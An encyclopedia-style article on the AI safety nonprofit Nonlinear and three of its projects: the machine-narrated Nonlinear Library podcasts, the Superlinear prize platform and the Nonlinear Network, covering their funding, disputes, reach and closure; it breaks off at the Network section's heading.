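# The Nonlinear Library, Superlinear and the Nonlinear Network: how three AI safety support projects worked and how long they lasted

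## What Nonlinear was and how it was funded

Nonlinear is a small American nonprofit that supports work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz launched it in March 2021, and Drew Spartz joined full time in April 2022. It did no technical research itself. Its three best-known projects served people who do, fund or read about such research: the Nonlinear Library, a set of podcasts in which a synthetic voice reads forum posts; Superlinear, a platform for prizes; and the Nonlinear Network, which let applicants submit one funding request to dozens of donors.

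Nonlinear developed within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. Many early funders and workers in AI safety belonged to it. Much of the writing on both subjects appears on three websites: the EA Forum, for the movement as a whole; LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI; and the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend. Readers' votes on a post add up to a score called karma, which helps determine how many other people see it. Nonlinear announced its projects on these forums and its critics replied below the posts, so much of what people know about the organisation comes from comment threads.

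### The founders and their plan

Before Nonlinear, Woods co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people set up charities in poverty and animal welfare, and Charity Science Health, which worked to raise vaccination rates in India. Emerson Spartz had founded Dose, a digital media company, and planned to help run Nonlinear part time while investing in start-ups. Five advisers, including Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, agreed to check the pair's ideas for hidden dangers.

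The Nonlinear Fund, as the organisation first called itself, published its plan on the EA Forum on 18 March 2021. Its analysts would look for promising ways to reduce the risk from AI, using a method close to Charity Entrepreneurship's. They would list as many ideas as possible in a spreadsheet, choose criteria such as cost-effectiveness, research how each idea did on each criterion, then look for facts that would rule out the leading candidates. Nonlinear would try to turn the remaining ideas into projects through grants, advocacy, requests for proposals or incubation. Incubation is a loose term, which the forum's wiki entry *Charity incubation* uses for training, advice, seed money, contacts and operational help for a new charity, and sometimes the search for founders.

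The founders were most enthusiastic about requests for proposals. An ordinary grantmaker chooses among existing projects, so a good idea that nobody is working on gets no money. With a request for proposals, the funder describes the work it wants, names a sum (the announcement's example was up to $200,000) and invites teams to bid. It interviews the strongest bidders, picks one and lets that team do the work, checking in perhaps once a month or once a year. This takes less management than hiring staff for the job.

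Readers were interested but questioned how two people without a background in technical AI safety would tell good interventions from bad ones. Woods replied that Nonlinear would stick to non-technical work for the time being, such as a service to find personal assistants for leading people in the field. It would also ask existing safety organisations which projects they wanted done and recruit machine learning experts as advisers. Another reader feared that a newcomer who seemed naive or slapdash could damage the reputation of everyone working in the area. This reader also raised the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful action becomes likely when many parties can each act alone, because only one of them has to misjudge it. Woods answered that she had dropped a project the year before because some experts objected, although their reasons had not convinced her.

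Little of the research and grantmaking process is visible in Nonlinear's later work. Drew Spartz later explained that the organisation took "Fund" out of its name because it wanted to launch projects as well as fund them, and that its focus had moved back and forth between AI safety and existential risk more generally (risks of human extinction or a comparably irreversible catastrophe). When a forum user asked whether the fund had ever made a grant or seeded an organisation, he named no grant, but said he was working on a fuller list and pointed to a basic one on Nonlinear's website. Nonlinear did give money away through its emergency fund in late 2022, but it did so in response to a crisis, not by working from spreadsheets of vetted ideas.

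Near the end of the announcement, under "technical help", Nonlinear advertised for people who could automate things for the EA community, giving an automatic EA podcast as an example. It launched the Library seven months later, which is the clearest link between the plan and a finished product.

### Why build services that run themselves

On a fundraising page written after the Library's launch, Nonlinear said the field was held back because it had plenty of money and talented people but few charities to spend the money or employ the people. It proposed launching dozens of new organisations to increase tenfold the number of talented people working on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do. Nonlinear put the number of people working to make AI safe at around one hundred, so a single founder who hired a hundred newcomers would double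 it.

That sum only counts people, and it assumes that the hundred newcomers would be good at the work and that somebody could manage them. The diagnosis also fits the three projects unevenly. Two other schemes that Nonlinear listed as incubated, a hiring agency for EA organisations and EA Houses, which matched people who had spare rooms with people who needed them, did concern staff and their living costs. The Library employed nobody new in AI safety; its purpose was to get more people through existing research. By the time of the Network, Nonlinear was reporting a different problem: donors wanted to pay for good safety projects but did not know where to find them, while applicants often knew of only one or two funders. Starting a new charity is not the obvious way to introduce donors to applicants.

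The projects share a way of working. At the Library's launch, Nonlinear described its general strategy as a search for "passive impact", the altruistic counterpart of passive income. A founder could pay once to set up something useful that would go on doing good with little upkeep. The host of *An interview with Kat Woods* traced her approach to Tim Ferriss's book *The 4-Hour Work Week* and summed it up as spending a lot of time at the start on charities that then run themselves.

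This approach appeals to a very small team because once a project needs no further attention, its founders can start another, and the number of projects is no longer limited by their working hours. The Library fits this description best, since software did the reading. The Network relied on donors to judge the applications, but somebody still had to collect them, pass them on and answer questions.

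A serious argument against working like this is that much of the good organisations do may come from a few exceptional ones, whose founders tend to stay for years and keep improving them. Founders who habitually launch projects and move on give up the chance to build one of these. Automated services also decay as feeds break, and somebody has to notice. A project that needs no attention will keep running even if it turns out to be useless or harmful, so it is important that someone checks whether it still makes a difference.

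### Where the money came from

In March 2021 The Nonlinear Fund told a reader that it had one donor "who is funding everything", but did not name the donor. It hoped to raise money later, both from people who wanted to fund particular ideas and from people who trusted its judgement in general.

The largest contribution on public record came in the first half of 2022. The grant list of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) shows that Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, gave $599,000 for Nonlinear's general support. Only two grants on the list were larger. Five recommenders each stated how valuable an extra dollar would be to each applicant at each level of funding, and adjusted those figures as they talked. Tallinn decided how far to defer to each recommender and could make final changes. The procedure is designed to favour applicants that at least one recommender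 is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes, so the grant is good evidence that someone well placed thought highly of Nonlinear, but weak evidence of a consensus. The list marks grants that a recommender wished to disown in public, and Nonlinear's has no such mark.

The second known grant was $250,000 from the Future Fund, the longtermist grantmaking programme of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The EA Forum wiki lists it alongside the Survival and Flourishing money. It is unclear what happened to the grant after FTX collapsed in November 2022. Nonlinear wrote that month that it was undecided about the ethics and legality of spending Future Fund money, which suggests that it had received at least some of the grant. Soon afterwards, one of its interns wrote in the same discussion that Nonlinear had "lost" the $250,000. These statements could both be true if Nonlinear had set the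 money aside in case the bankruptcy estate demanded it back, but nobody in the thread said so. Drew Spartz said that the grant did not cover emergency grants to other people.

It is harder to tell how much came from Emerson Spartz himself. Under Nonlinear's emergency fund announcement, Drew Spartz wrote that Emerson was "donating six figures annually", and a reply on Nonlinear's behalf to a critic of Emerson's influence put his share at less than 10% of the organisation's funds.

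The two statements are compatible only if Nonlinear received a good deal of other money. The two known grants add up to $849,000. If Emerson gave $100,000, the smallest six-figure sum, only once, his share of the total would be about 10.5%, already above 10%. If he gave that much in each of two years, everyone else would have to have given more than $1.8 million, over twice the known grants, to keep his share below 10%. Drew Spartz did mention other private donors, and the unnamed donor of 2021 may have been one of them, so the lower figure could well be right, but public records do not show enough to confirm it. Emerson's share matters because the critic's point was that an organisation able to fund itself at the start is independent and does not have to win over outside funders first.

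Tallinn's grant reached Nonlinear through a charity called Rethink Charity because of a problem with tax status. The founders had planned to use Spartz Philanthropies, a dormant entity that Emerson had set up in 2018, but in 2021 the IRS revoked its tax exemption for three years of missing returns. According to Drew Spartz, Nonlinear had filed for an extension that the IRS overlooked, and Nonlinear appealed. Meanwhile, Rethink Charity acted as fiscal sponsor, meaning that it received tax-deductible donations on Nonlinear's behalf. The appeal took so long that Drew Spartz set up a new entity, Nonlinear, Inc.

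Grantable's *Nonlinear Inc*, a profile drawn from tax filings, shows that Rethink Charity passed about $781,000 to the new entity over 2022 and 2023. Most of this is probably money that donors had already given through the sponsor, so adding it to the grants above would count it twice. Grantable lists the officers in the 2024 filing as Drew (under the name Andrew), Emerson and Thomas Spartz. Only Drew had a salary, $30,000 for a reported 40 hours a week.

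By then the organisation was drawing on its reserves. Lucido Data's *Nonlinear Inc*, based on the same kind of filing, lists revenue of $65,000 and expenses of $217,000 for 2024. By Grantable's figures, it held $757,000 in assets, enough for about three and a half years of spending at that rate with no new income. Although it had set out as a fund, it awarded only one grant that year, of about $6,000.

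### The dispute over staff

In November 2022 an anonymous commenter who had never worked at Nonlinear wrote under the emergency fund announcement that Woods and Emerson Spartz had mistreated employees and interns and broken promises about pay and mentorship. The commenter called this gossip without hard evidence, but thought it was basically accurate. Nonlinear replied that it had paid what it agreed to pay and could show bank records, that two people had left, and that it had always been open that its internships were unpaid. Two people interning there at the time described good experiences. *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, posted on 7 September 2023, made detailed public allegations, and Woods published a long rebuttal, *Nonlinear's Evidence*, on 12 December 2023.

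### Dates

People often place the Network in 2021–2022, alongside the Library. That is too early. Only its forerunner, the emergency fund, belongs to those years, and the Network's own launch post names that fund as its inspiration. The order of events was this:

- 18 March 2021: Woods announced The Nonlinear Fund, by the date in the EA Forum wiki.
- 19 October 2021: the Library launched, again by the wiki's date.
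- 22 September 2022: Superlinear was already running by this day, when Drew Spartz (2022), in *The $100,000 Truman Prize*, advertised a prize on it. Its exact opening date is less certain.
- November 2022: Nonlinear opened the emergency fund for people who had been counting on Future Fund grants.
- 12 April 2023: the Network opened with a post by Woods, Emerson Spartz and Drew Spartz (2023), *Apply to >30 AI safety funders in one application*.
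- 26 September 2024: the Library announced that it would publish no more episodes, in a notice that survives on a podcast directory's page, Pod Engine's *The Nonlinear Library*.

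## The Nonlinear Library: forum posts turned into podcasts

In the Library's launch post, Nonlinear argued that a report nobody reads almost never changes anything, and that researchers neglect promotion because they would rather do more research. It thought even the top posts on the EA Forum reach only a small percentage of the community. Audio could extend that reach because people can listen while they commute, exercise or do chores.

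### From forum post to podcast app

The software first picked posts by karma. A post needed 25 karma on the EA Forum or 30 on LessWrong, while the Alignment Forum had no threshold because it published so little. Nonlinear set these levels based on how often each forum published, how relevant its posts were to EA, and how good posts tended to be at a given score. There was hardly any other filter. Woods said she might remove a post that was a very clear information hazard (knowledge that is dangerous to spread), but otherwise she wanted the voters to do the moderating.

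Text-to-speech software then turned each post into audio. A commenter recognised the voice as "Matthew" from Amazon Polly, a commercial service, and Woods confirmed this. The same commenter said that producing such speech took two lines of code. Preparing the text was harder, and Nonlinear spent time fixing odd formatting and mispronunciations and set up a form where listeners could report more. Each episode opened with a standard greeting, followed by the post's title, author, date and forum.

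The episodes went out as an ordinary podcast on Spotify, Apple, Google Podcasts and Pocket Casts. Nonlinear had tried dozens of text-to-speech apps, but they crashed, lost the listener's place, capped the speed, or made people stop every few minutes to choose another article. A podcast app keeps a queue and fetches new episodes automatically, so the Library's main improvement over those apps was in how it delivered the audio.

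In April 2022 Nonlinear added a separate feed for each forum. Listeners had asked for this because a crowded feed put them off listening at all. It also released "top of all time" playlists of about 400 highly upvoted posts from each forum. Highly upvoted posts were not always worth hearing. One listener pointed out that the top four posts on the LessWrong playlist included a list of recommended textbooks and the preface to a book.

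### Where the automation failed

Some episodes were missing or incomplete. In comments on the launch post, listeners reported 22-second episodes that contained only the introduction and sign-off. A regular user found that the feed had begun to skip many EA Forum posts above the threshold, and another noticed that all episodes from before 20 October had disappeared from Spotify and Apple. Nonlinear replied to some of these reports, saying it was working on the problem.

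The most common request was for a link to the original post. Much of a forum post's value is in the comments, and listeners who wanted to read them or vote had to search for the page. One listener thought Nonlinear had left the links out deliberately, to keep outsiders from flooding the forums. Woods said this was wrong and blamed the podcast players and Nonlinear's own set-up. She got links working on some of the smaller feeds. The LessWrong feed on TuneIn, a radio and podcast service, has one at the top of each description. The main feed's descriptions still lacked them in September 2024.

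The voice also ran headings and quotations into the surrounding text and did not indicate missing figures or hyperlinks. Woods said early on that Nonlinear was considering rules to exclude posts with too many images or numbers, or a spoken warning at the start. If it ever wrote such rules, they did not exclude "Glitch Token Catalog", which the Library published on 22 September 2024, four days before it closed. Much of that post is a table of character strings from the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, with the number of files in which each string occurs. The episode lasts two hours and fifty minutes. Formulas were probably also hard to follow, since the description of another episode from the same day still contains raw mathematical markup.

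### What an episode cost and what it was worth

Nonlinear estimated that a machine-read episode cost about $1. After looking into hiring remote workers to read the posts, it concluded that they would cost at least $30 per post. The podcast app Castbox listed 4,976 episodes in the main feed in November 2025. At those prices, the episodes would have cost about $5,000 by machine and at least $149,000 with human readers. Nonlinear also guessed that people could record seven posts a week with a lot of management. At that rate, recording the same episodes would have taken more than thirteen years.

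Both prices are probably too low. The $1 seems to cover only the speech software, not the work of writing and repairing the program. TYPE III AUDIO, a company that later narrated posts for the forums, paid far more than $30 for human readings. Its announcement *You can now listen to >100 karma posts from the EA Forum archive* (2023) puts the price at $500 per finished hour, or $125 for a fifteen-minute post. It also reports that listeners finished machine-read and human-read episodes at similar rates, which supports Nonlinear's choice of machine narration. A volunteer project that began reading EA Forum posts aloud in July 2021 also supports that choice, because by December 2022 it had not narrated a post since January.

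In its launch post, Nonlinear used purely hypothetical numbers to show why such a cheap service could matter. A researcher spends 100 hours on a report, and each relevant person who reads it produces $1,000 of good. The report gets 500 views on the forum and a fifth of the viewers finish it, so 100 readers produce $100,000, or $1,000 per hour of work. The researcher then spends one more hour posting links elsewhere and gains another 100 readers, which brings the total to $200,000 for 101 hours, or about $1,980 per hour. If 100 more people listen to the report on their way to work, the total rises to $300,000, or about $2,970 per hour, without any extra work by the researcher.

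The arithmetic is right, but the estimate holds only if no listener would otherwise have read the report. If half of them would have read it anyway, the figure falls to about $2,475 an hour. If four in five would have, it is $2,178, and if all of them would have, audio adds only convenience. There is reason to think many listeners would have read the posts anyway, because the Library picked posts that already had votes, and therefore readers, and advertised on the forums where those readers were. Some listeners already had other software to read posts to them. Audio also doesn't increase the total amount of research people take in when they listen to one forum post in place of another.

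Some comments suggest otherwise. Three months after the launch, one listener said that the Library had replaced almost all of their "more vapid listening" and got them through an extra 10 to 20 hours of material a week. Another had listened to six posts while walking a baby to sleep at five in the morning, when few people would be reading. Several others said they were getting through more forum writing than before. People who write to say thank you are not a fair sample, but their comments show that at least some of the listening was new.

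The speech for each episode cost $1, so one new listener per episode would cover it even if a listener were worth only a dollar, a thousandth of the sum in the example. Nonlinear also argued that a few pieces of research matter far more than the rest and nobody can tell in advance which, so a small boost to everything would reach the important ones. This is a good argument for breadth, though it assumes that the important work is on the forums. One commenter, who had considered building something similar, thought that the best AI safety researchers would rather listen to academic papers, which text-to-speech handled badly because of their formatting.

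### The dispute over consent

Nonlinear did not ask authors before it converted their posts. When a reader raised this at the launch, Woods replied that a bot did the converting and that nearly all authors would be glad of a larger audience. Those who were not could fill in a form to withdraw one article or all of them. She estimated that more than 99.9% of authors would be happy and less than 0.01% unhappy. A commenter pointed out that the two figures were inconsistent. The second was also wrong, since 0.01% is one author in ten thousand, and the EA Forum had fewer than ten thousand authors, one of whom had already complained.

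The legal argument in the comments was inconclusive, and several participants said they were not lawyers. One thought the podcast might fall under fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, because it made little profit and nobody was selling forum posts. Someone replied that the Library copied each post in full, added no commentary, and took away the author's chance to sell an audio version. Another defender argued that only the authors could sue, so the Library just had to keep them happy. A participant whose data EA organisations had misused on the same reasoning disagreed.

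Another defence was that the Library was a reading tool, not a new work derived from the post. The commenter who suggested this felt uneasy about somebody turning their posts into a podcast, but had no objection to a browser extension that reads any page aloud, and saw the Library as early access to such a tool. The comparison holds for the audio, but an extension reads a page to one person who has asked for it, while the Library published copies under its own name to anyone who subscribed. One author who was willing in principle to appear on podcasts wanted to look at each service first and decide whether to be associated with it. An extension does not raise that problem, and a private feed for each listener, which another commenter proposed, would have avoided most of it.

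Woods also said that asking everybody was not feasible. A commenter replied that a program that could find a post, check its karma and turn it into speech could presumably also message the author and wait for a yes. Another admitted that they would accidentally ignore at least 20% of such messages. If that is typical, the Library would have lost about a fifth of the posts by willing authors if it had asked first, a real loss that would still have left most of the project intact.

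The opt-out failed in at least one case. Kirsten, a forum user who had objected at the launch, filled in the opt-out form even though she thought it was not good enough. In April 2022 she found her posts on Spotify and complained under the announcement of the playlists. Woods replied within minutes, apologised and had the episodes removed. She explained that the main feed automatically excluded people who had opted out, but the playlists were a one-off and did not use the same code. She said Nonlinear would add a check to its template for new channels. A commenter estimated that filtering out a username takes about three lines of code. The fix was reasonable, but Nonlinear had justified not asking authors for permission by saying it was easy to opt out, and Kirsten had to find the error herself.

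The EA Forum removed most of the legal doubt later that year. In October 2022, West (2022) proposed a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse a text on stated conditions, in *Changing Licences on the EA Forum*, and gave audio adaptations as one reason. The final version, which West (2022) announced in *New Forum License*, applied to everything posted from 1 December 2022 and allowed anyone to adapt a post, even commercially, if they credited the author. Older posts kept their old terms. When the Forum extended its own narrations to older posts in August 2023, Kirsten asked whether the team had permission to use them. The reply was that it did not and that somebody would email the authors.

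### How many people listened

Neither the launch post nor the closing notice gives a download figure. A LessWrong author asked Nonlinear to publish its listening statistics so that writers could see how their posts did as podcasts, but the only public numbers come from podcast directories and are hard to reconcile with each other.

One listener reported that the podcast index Listen Notes showed 5,791 episodes over two years. Castbox later showed only 4,976, probably because the main feed had dropped its oldest episodes. Pod Engine's April 2025 listing gives the podcast's start date as 18 April 2023, a year and a half after the actual launch. The Nonlinear Library's separate EA Forum feed had 2,558 episodes on the directory PodM8 in August 2025, but the feeds overlap, so adding their totals would count many posts twice. The evidence doesn't support a total much more precise than the closing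 notice's "thousands of episodes".

Castbox also shows 22 subscribers and 6,866 plays for the main feed, or fewer than one and a half plays per episode. These figures are weak evidence of the total across all apps, because Castbox is just one app and was not among the four that Nonlinear advertised at the launch.

The forums' later narrations give a better idea of the demand. TYPE III AUDIO's *Review of 2023 Q2* (2023) reports that it narrated more than 200 EA Forum posts in June 2023 and that they received roughly 500 hours of listening. The archive announcement gives totals of about 400 hours for June and 300 for July. Either June figure averages at most two and a half hours per post, or about ten complete plays of a fifteen-minute narration. The Library's own audience may well have been larger, because the forum service was new and included unpopular posts, and some people were presumably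 still using the Library. Still, the 100 listeners in Nonlinear's example look optimistic for an ordinary post.

### How the forums took over

LessWrong had a podcast of selected posts by June 2022, judging by the dates of comments about it. The EA Forum followed in December 2022 with human readings of some of its best posts. *Announcing EA Forum Podcast* (2022) expressed hope of working with Nonlinear on better machine narration for most or all of the others.

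On 30 May, peterhartree, Walker and colleagues (2023) used *Announcement* to introduce a pilot that narrated every new EA Forum post. They called it "Nonlinear Library 2.0" and thanked Woods and her team for their advice. The improvements they listed closely match the complaints about the original. Spoken notes marked headings, lists and images, the voice skipped long web addresses and academic citations, and every episode description linked to the post. People could also listen on the post's own page without a podcast app. Posts with more than 30 karma went to one podcast feed, and those with more than 125 went to a more selective one. TYPE III AUDIO's *Announcement* introduced a similar trial on LessWrong on 20 July 2023.

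A commenter speaking for the EA Forum later explained why it used machine narration. Narrating every post this way cost the same as paying professionals to read a few posts a week, and most people read a post within days of publication, before a human recording is likely to be ready. Nonlinear had made much the same case in 2021. The commenter also thought that TYPE III AUDIO already sounded better than the Library, largely because it used newer speech software.

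The Library ran alongside its replacements for more than a year. On 26 September 2024 it announced in a one-minute episode that it would stop, because the forums now had official audio and further episodes would not have "any counterfactual impact", meaning that they would not change what people could hear. The episode included directions to the official feeds.

This was a sensible reason to stop, and few projects close for such a reason while they still work. It was a little overstated, since the Library also combined all three forums in a single feed and included every Alignment Forum post regardless of karma. The reason applied almost as well in the summer of 2023, once both pilots were running.

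The same test applies to the Library's earlier years. If the EA Forum would have started its own narrations in May 2023 anyway, the Library provided them about nineteen months sooner. If the Forum acted because the Library had shown that people would listen, the Library contributed more. The name "Nonlinear Library 2.0" and the thanks for advice suggest some influence. But at least two people commented on the launch post that they had been thinking of building something similar, and a third had already done so for the blog Astral Codex Ten, so someone else would probably have built a similar service before long.

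Many of the old episodes are still available. Audible listed the podcast in April 2026, with the closing notice first, though the main feed's earliest episodes seem to have gone. The official feeds were still active in 2026. The selective EA Forum podcast released 165 episodes in 2025 and 59 more by early May 2026, far fewer than the Library used to publish. LessWrong's equivalent released an episode on 5 February 2026 and ranked 96th in Apple's British chart for technology podcasts that day. After a listener survey in December 2024, the EA Forum's narrators kept their existing synthetic voice, "Ryan". They explained in *EA Forum audio help us choose the new voice* that regular listeners were used to it and that some evidence suggested more expressive voices are harder to follow at high speed.

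## Superlinear: a platform for prizes and bounties

The Library spread existing writing. With Superlinear, Nonlinear tried to get more people to do useful work by offering money for results.

A grantmaker reads proposals, picks an applicant and pays before anyone knows whether the project will succeed. A prize pays out afterwards, and usually anyone can try for it. Challenge Works (2026), a British organisation that runs prizes, points out that this leaves the competitors, rather than the funder, to estimate what the work will cost and decide how to do it. They also take on the risk, since someone who spends three months on a losing entry gets nothing. A bounty is a prize for a particular task, often a small one, and Nonlinear used the two words more or less interchangeably.

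Drew Spartz argued that hundreds of people worked for EA organisations while thousands more only followed the movement online, and that enough prizes would give this second group something to do. A prize judge can assess a stranger's finished work instead of guessing their ability from a CV. In this sense a prize works as an audition, as Peter Wildeford put it in *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk* (2022).

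### From one bounty to a platform

Nonlinear had tried the idea on a small scale a year earlier. In *I'll pay you a $1,000 bounty*, posted on 2 November 2021, Emerson Spartz (2021) promised $1,000 to anyone who suggested a bounty on existential risk that he could get funded. He gave an 80% chance that at least one suggestion would get funding by the end of February 2022 and expected that about two would. He also wanted to find a way to do this at 100 times the scale. Readers proposed prizes for videos introducing AI safety, payments to people who published their old grant applications, and $5 million for a leading mathematician to spend a year on the problem. One reader preferred grants for most tasks, because several people might do the same work for a bounty that only one of them could collect.

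By September 2022 Superlinear was running as a website where visitors could browse and compete for prizes, propose new ones for Nonlinear to fund, or add their own money to an existing prize pool. Drew Spartz announced a $500,000 prize fund and invited applications from "regrantors", people who would receive a budget to award at their own discretion. He wanted ten or more, with up to $50,000 each, and hoped donors would soon be able to choose among more than 1,000 prizes.

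The $500,000 fund would have covered only ten full budgets, or 1,000 prizes of $500, so the larger vision depended on other donors. Spartz did not name the source of the money. The amount was nearly three-fifths of all the grants Nonlinear is known to have received. Part of that grant money came from FTX's Future Fund, which collapsed seven weeks after the announcement.

A prize platform also needs entrants to trust its decisions. This was Matthew Barnett's main worry in *A proposal for a small inducement prize platform* (2021), which had suggested something similar to Superlinear. He had seen people on Metaculus, a forecasting site, get angry when they thought a question had been resolved wrongly, although they had no money at stake. He proposed letting users bid for the paid job of arbitrating a bounty. At Superlinear, the platform or the prize's sponsor chose the judges.

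### The Truman Prize

On 22 September 2022, Drew Spartz announced the Truman Prize, which David Manheim had devised. It rewarded people for giving up credit when this helped their work do more good. The name comes from a remark attributed to Harry Truman about how much people can accomplish if they don't care who gets the credit. As a rough test, someone might qualify if they had done something noteworthy that nobody could praise in a public forum post.

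In one of Spartz's examples, a government employee named Greg quietly helps to start a controversial line of research. Someone who knows about it nominates him, with enough detail for another person to confirm the story. If the nomination looks promising, Superlinear passes it to whichever of the prize's eight judges knows the field best. The judges included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, and Wildeford. The chosen judge recruits two helpers, who need not be judges, and they check what Greg did with someone in a position to know. The three then decide whether he deserves an award and how much they can safely reveal. They sign the decision, and their names are always public. Greg gets $5,000, and Superlinear announces only that the originator of a research idea has won and that it will name the person in five years.

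This procedure could establish that Greg had the idea and that others received the credit, but it would be hard to show that his silence helped, because that depends on how the project would have gone with his name on it. The three signatures are also not independent checks, since one judge picks the other two people and all of them may rely on the same witness. When an award hides both the winner and the work, the public learns only that three named people vouch for it. Some good deeds would leave nothing to verify. One commenter joked about hoping for a reward for all the dangerous ideas they had kept to themselves, which they couldn't prove.

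The $100,000 pool could pay for ten to twenty awards at the planned $5,000 to $10,000 each. Some readers expected a single winner because of the title, "The $100,000 Truman Prize", and one objected that the prize was worth two years' salary. After these complaints, the text described the sum as a prize pool, but the title stayed the same.

Commenters raised more serious problems with secrecy. One argued that four of the five examples in the announcement were bad behaviour, including Greg's, because he was avoiding scrutiny by the public and elected officials. The organisers' side replied that the judges would not reward harmful acts and would expose any misconduct that reached them. This reasonably answers the concern about misconduct, but the commenter also objected to the concealment, which the prize rewarded.

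Paying officials was another problem. A reader warned that a cash award for something a civil servant did at work could break gift rules, and that a promise to pay after they left government would still look like a bribe. Spartz changed the example to say that Greg would receive the money in accordance with local laws. Another reply suggested giving officials recognition without the cash, though Greg would have remained anonymous for five years.

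### The argument over Truman's name

The longest discussion was about whether Nonlinear should have asked permission to use Truman's name. A commenter called Ryan thought naming a prize after someone implies that their family or estate approves. He cited the Association for Computing Machinery, which requires a statement of permission from the person or the estate. He knew of projects that had to change their names, and thought renaming a prize would damage its prestige. He had sent Nonlinear a draft of the objection a couple of weeks before.

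Manheim at first wanted to consult a lawyer. After looking into it himself, he replied that the National Archives runs Truman's presidential library without the family, that the Truman Foundation is not part of an estate, and that apparently nobody could give permission. He thought the computing association's rule was meant for the living and the recently dead, and Truman had died fifty years earlier.

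Drew Spartz argued that a complaint was unlikely, because a descendant would have to hear of the prize, dislike it and care enough to complain. If that happened, he said, Nonlinear would change the name. He thought that asking first might take months and that an inspiring name would make the prize more effective. He also said that a partner with experience in intellectual property law was not worried.

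Manheim's reply is the stronger of the two because it implies that there was nobody whose permission Nonlinear needed. Spartz treated renaming as a minor matter, which overlooks Ryan's point about prestige. With the Library, Nonlinear had also relied on fixing problems after someone complained, but here there was probably nobody to complain.

### Do prizes work?

The evidence that prizes spur innovation is thin. Rethink Priorities reviewed it for Open Philanthropy, a large funder, in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* (2022), published less than six weeks after the Truman announcement. The reviewers found only one study that tried to measure whether prizes with a goal set in advance cause more innovation. It covered agricultural competitions in England between 1839 and 1939, and in one version of the analysis an extra medal was associated with 8% more patents. The reviewers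 believed that the effect was positive but doubted that it was very informative about modern prizes.

The reviewers found better evidence for prizes that honour past achievements, as the Truman Prize did. A study of 405 scientific prizes found that after an award, the winning topic had about 40% more publications and 37% more newcomers than comparable topics. But a prize presumably has this effect because people hear who won and for what, and the Truman Prize was designed to withhold at least some of that information. They also concluded that prestige usually motivates competitors more than cash does, and an anonymous winner gets very little prestige.

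One finding supports Nonlinear's hopes for outsiders. In 166 scientific challenges on an online platform, people whose field was further from the problem were more likely to solve it. But judges could recognise solutions to those challenges, and prizes are usually recommended when the goal is clear but the way to reach it is not. In AI safety, the goal was often unclear too. When readers of Emerson Spartz's bounty post discussed paying top mathematicians, one relayed a view from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, that the field had no well-defined mathematical questions to give them.

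An earlier AI alignment prize is a closer comparison, and it suggests the opposite. A commenter who worked on LessWrong looked at its 16 awards and could not find a winner with an unrelated full-time job. All the winners seemed either to work on alignment already or to have financial support that gave them time for it. The commenter had not entered because a competitive entry would have taken about a month.

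Wildeford's notes, which he published three weeks before the Truman announcement named him as a judge, help explain this. People can't treat their own finances as a series of fair bets, and many have no savings to live on while they prepare an entry. Sponsors often explain what they want less clearly than they think, and a good entrant may find that the judges wanted something else. He recommended larger prizes, smaller awards for good attempts, payments at milestones, and start-up money for promising teams, which is really a grant. A commenter added that publishing a poor entry could hurt their reputation. Another thought that people with less of a reputation to lose, the group Superlinear was after, might enter for the chance to gain one.

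Prizes also use a lot of labour that never appears in the sponsor's accounts. A commenter on Wildeford's post estimated the hours that went into Open Philanthropy's Cause Exploration Prizes, a contest for ideas about what to fund. At 27 hours to write and 1.4 hours to judge each of the 143 entries, the total was about 4,060 hours, or two years of full-time work. The contest offered $120,000, or about $31 for each hour the entrants spent. That average is decent, but the money goes to the winners, and the hours per entry were a guess. Others in the thread thought that so many different perspectives were worth two years of work.

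Whether this hidden labour is a benefit depends on who supplies it. Rethink Priorities guessed that competitors for a large prize spend two to ten times its cash value, which suits a government that wants companies to invest in a neglected technology, but is less attractive when the competitors are altruists who would otherwise have done something useful. One EA Forum user spent a few hours on a story for a creative writing contest, missed the deadline, and later suspected that the time would have done more good elsewhere. The user worried that large, general prizes would lead many people to do the same, and preferred narrow contests or rewards for work already done. The Truman Prize mostly avoids this problem because nobody prepares an entry for it.

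Superlinear's other well-documented prize reduced the risk in a different way. *Announcing the Most Important Century Writing Prize* (2022) offered $500 for any post of about 1,000 words or more that engaged seriously with Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this century may be the most important in history. Writers did not have to compete, since the organisers expected to reward most good-faith attempts, and there was no deadline. They could email a one-paragraph sketch to check whether they were on the right track, then claim the money through a form on Superlinear's site. Each person could win only once. The organisers kept the right to change the amount or the criteria, so some risk remained with the writer, but these terms address most of Wildeford's complaints and make the prize much like an ordinary fee for an article.

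The prizes also required work from the organisers, who promised feedback on sketches within a week and a decision on entries within two. If each of 1,000 prizes had attracted ten entries, judging them at 1.4 hours each would have taken one person about seven years of full-time work. That workload is hard to reconcile with Nonlinear's preference for projects that run themselves.

The prizes also drew limited attention. The Future Fund announced its own AI Worldview Prize the day after the Truman Prize. The EA Forum's wiki page *Prizes and contests* shows 255 karma for that announcement, compared with 37 for the Truman Prize and 48 for the writing prize.

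### What Superlinear paid out

The only public count of payments comes from Emerson Spartz. About a year after his original bounty post, he told a reader who asked about the idea of a bounty platform that Superlinear had paid "a few dozen bounties", but he gave no amounts or recipients. If he meant 36, the total would be $18,000 at $500 each (less than 4% of the announced fund) and $180,000 at $5,000 each (more than a third). In another forum comment, Drew Spartz mentioned that Nonlinear had paid for one project through a bounty, but he did not say how much. Neither reported whether the 2021 experiment had produced the two funded ideas that Emerson expected.

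There is no known announcement of a Truman Prize winner, of money going to a regrantor, or of a $500 payment for an essay. The lack of a Truman Prize announcement is the most significant, because the rules required the three people behind each award to be named even when the winner was not. Any award should therefore have been made public, though the notice may have appeared only on Superlinear's own site. Nonlinear announced the sums of $100,000 and $500,000, but no public record shows how much of either it spent.

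Nonlinear does not seem to have announced that Superlinear was closing, either. The last traceable dated offer is the writing prize of 31 October 2022. Drew Spartz's forum profile lists him as the founder of both Superlinear and the Nonlinear Network, so he was probably still describing himself as Superlinear's founder in 2023, when the Network opened. A LessWrong comment of 10 February 2024 linked to the Truman announcement and is the latest dated mention of the prize.

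## The Nonlinear Network: one application shown to many funders

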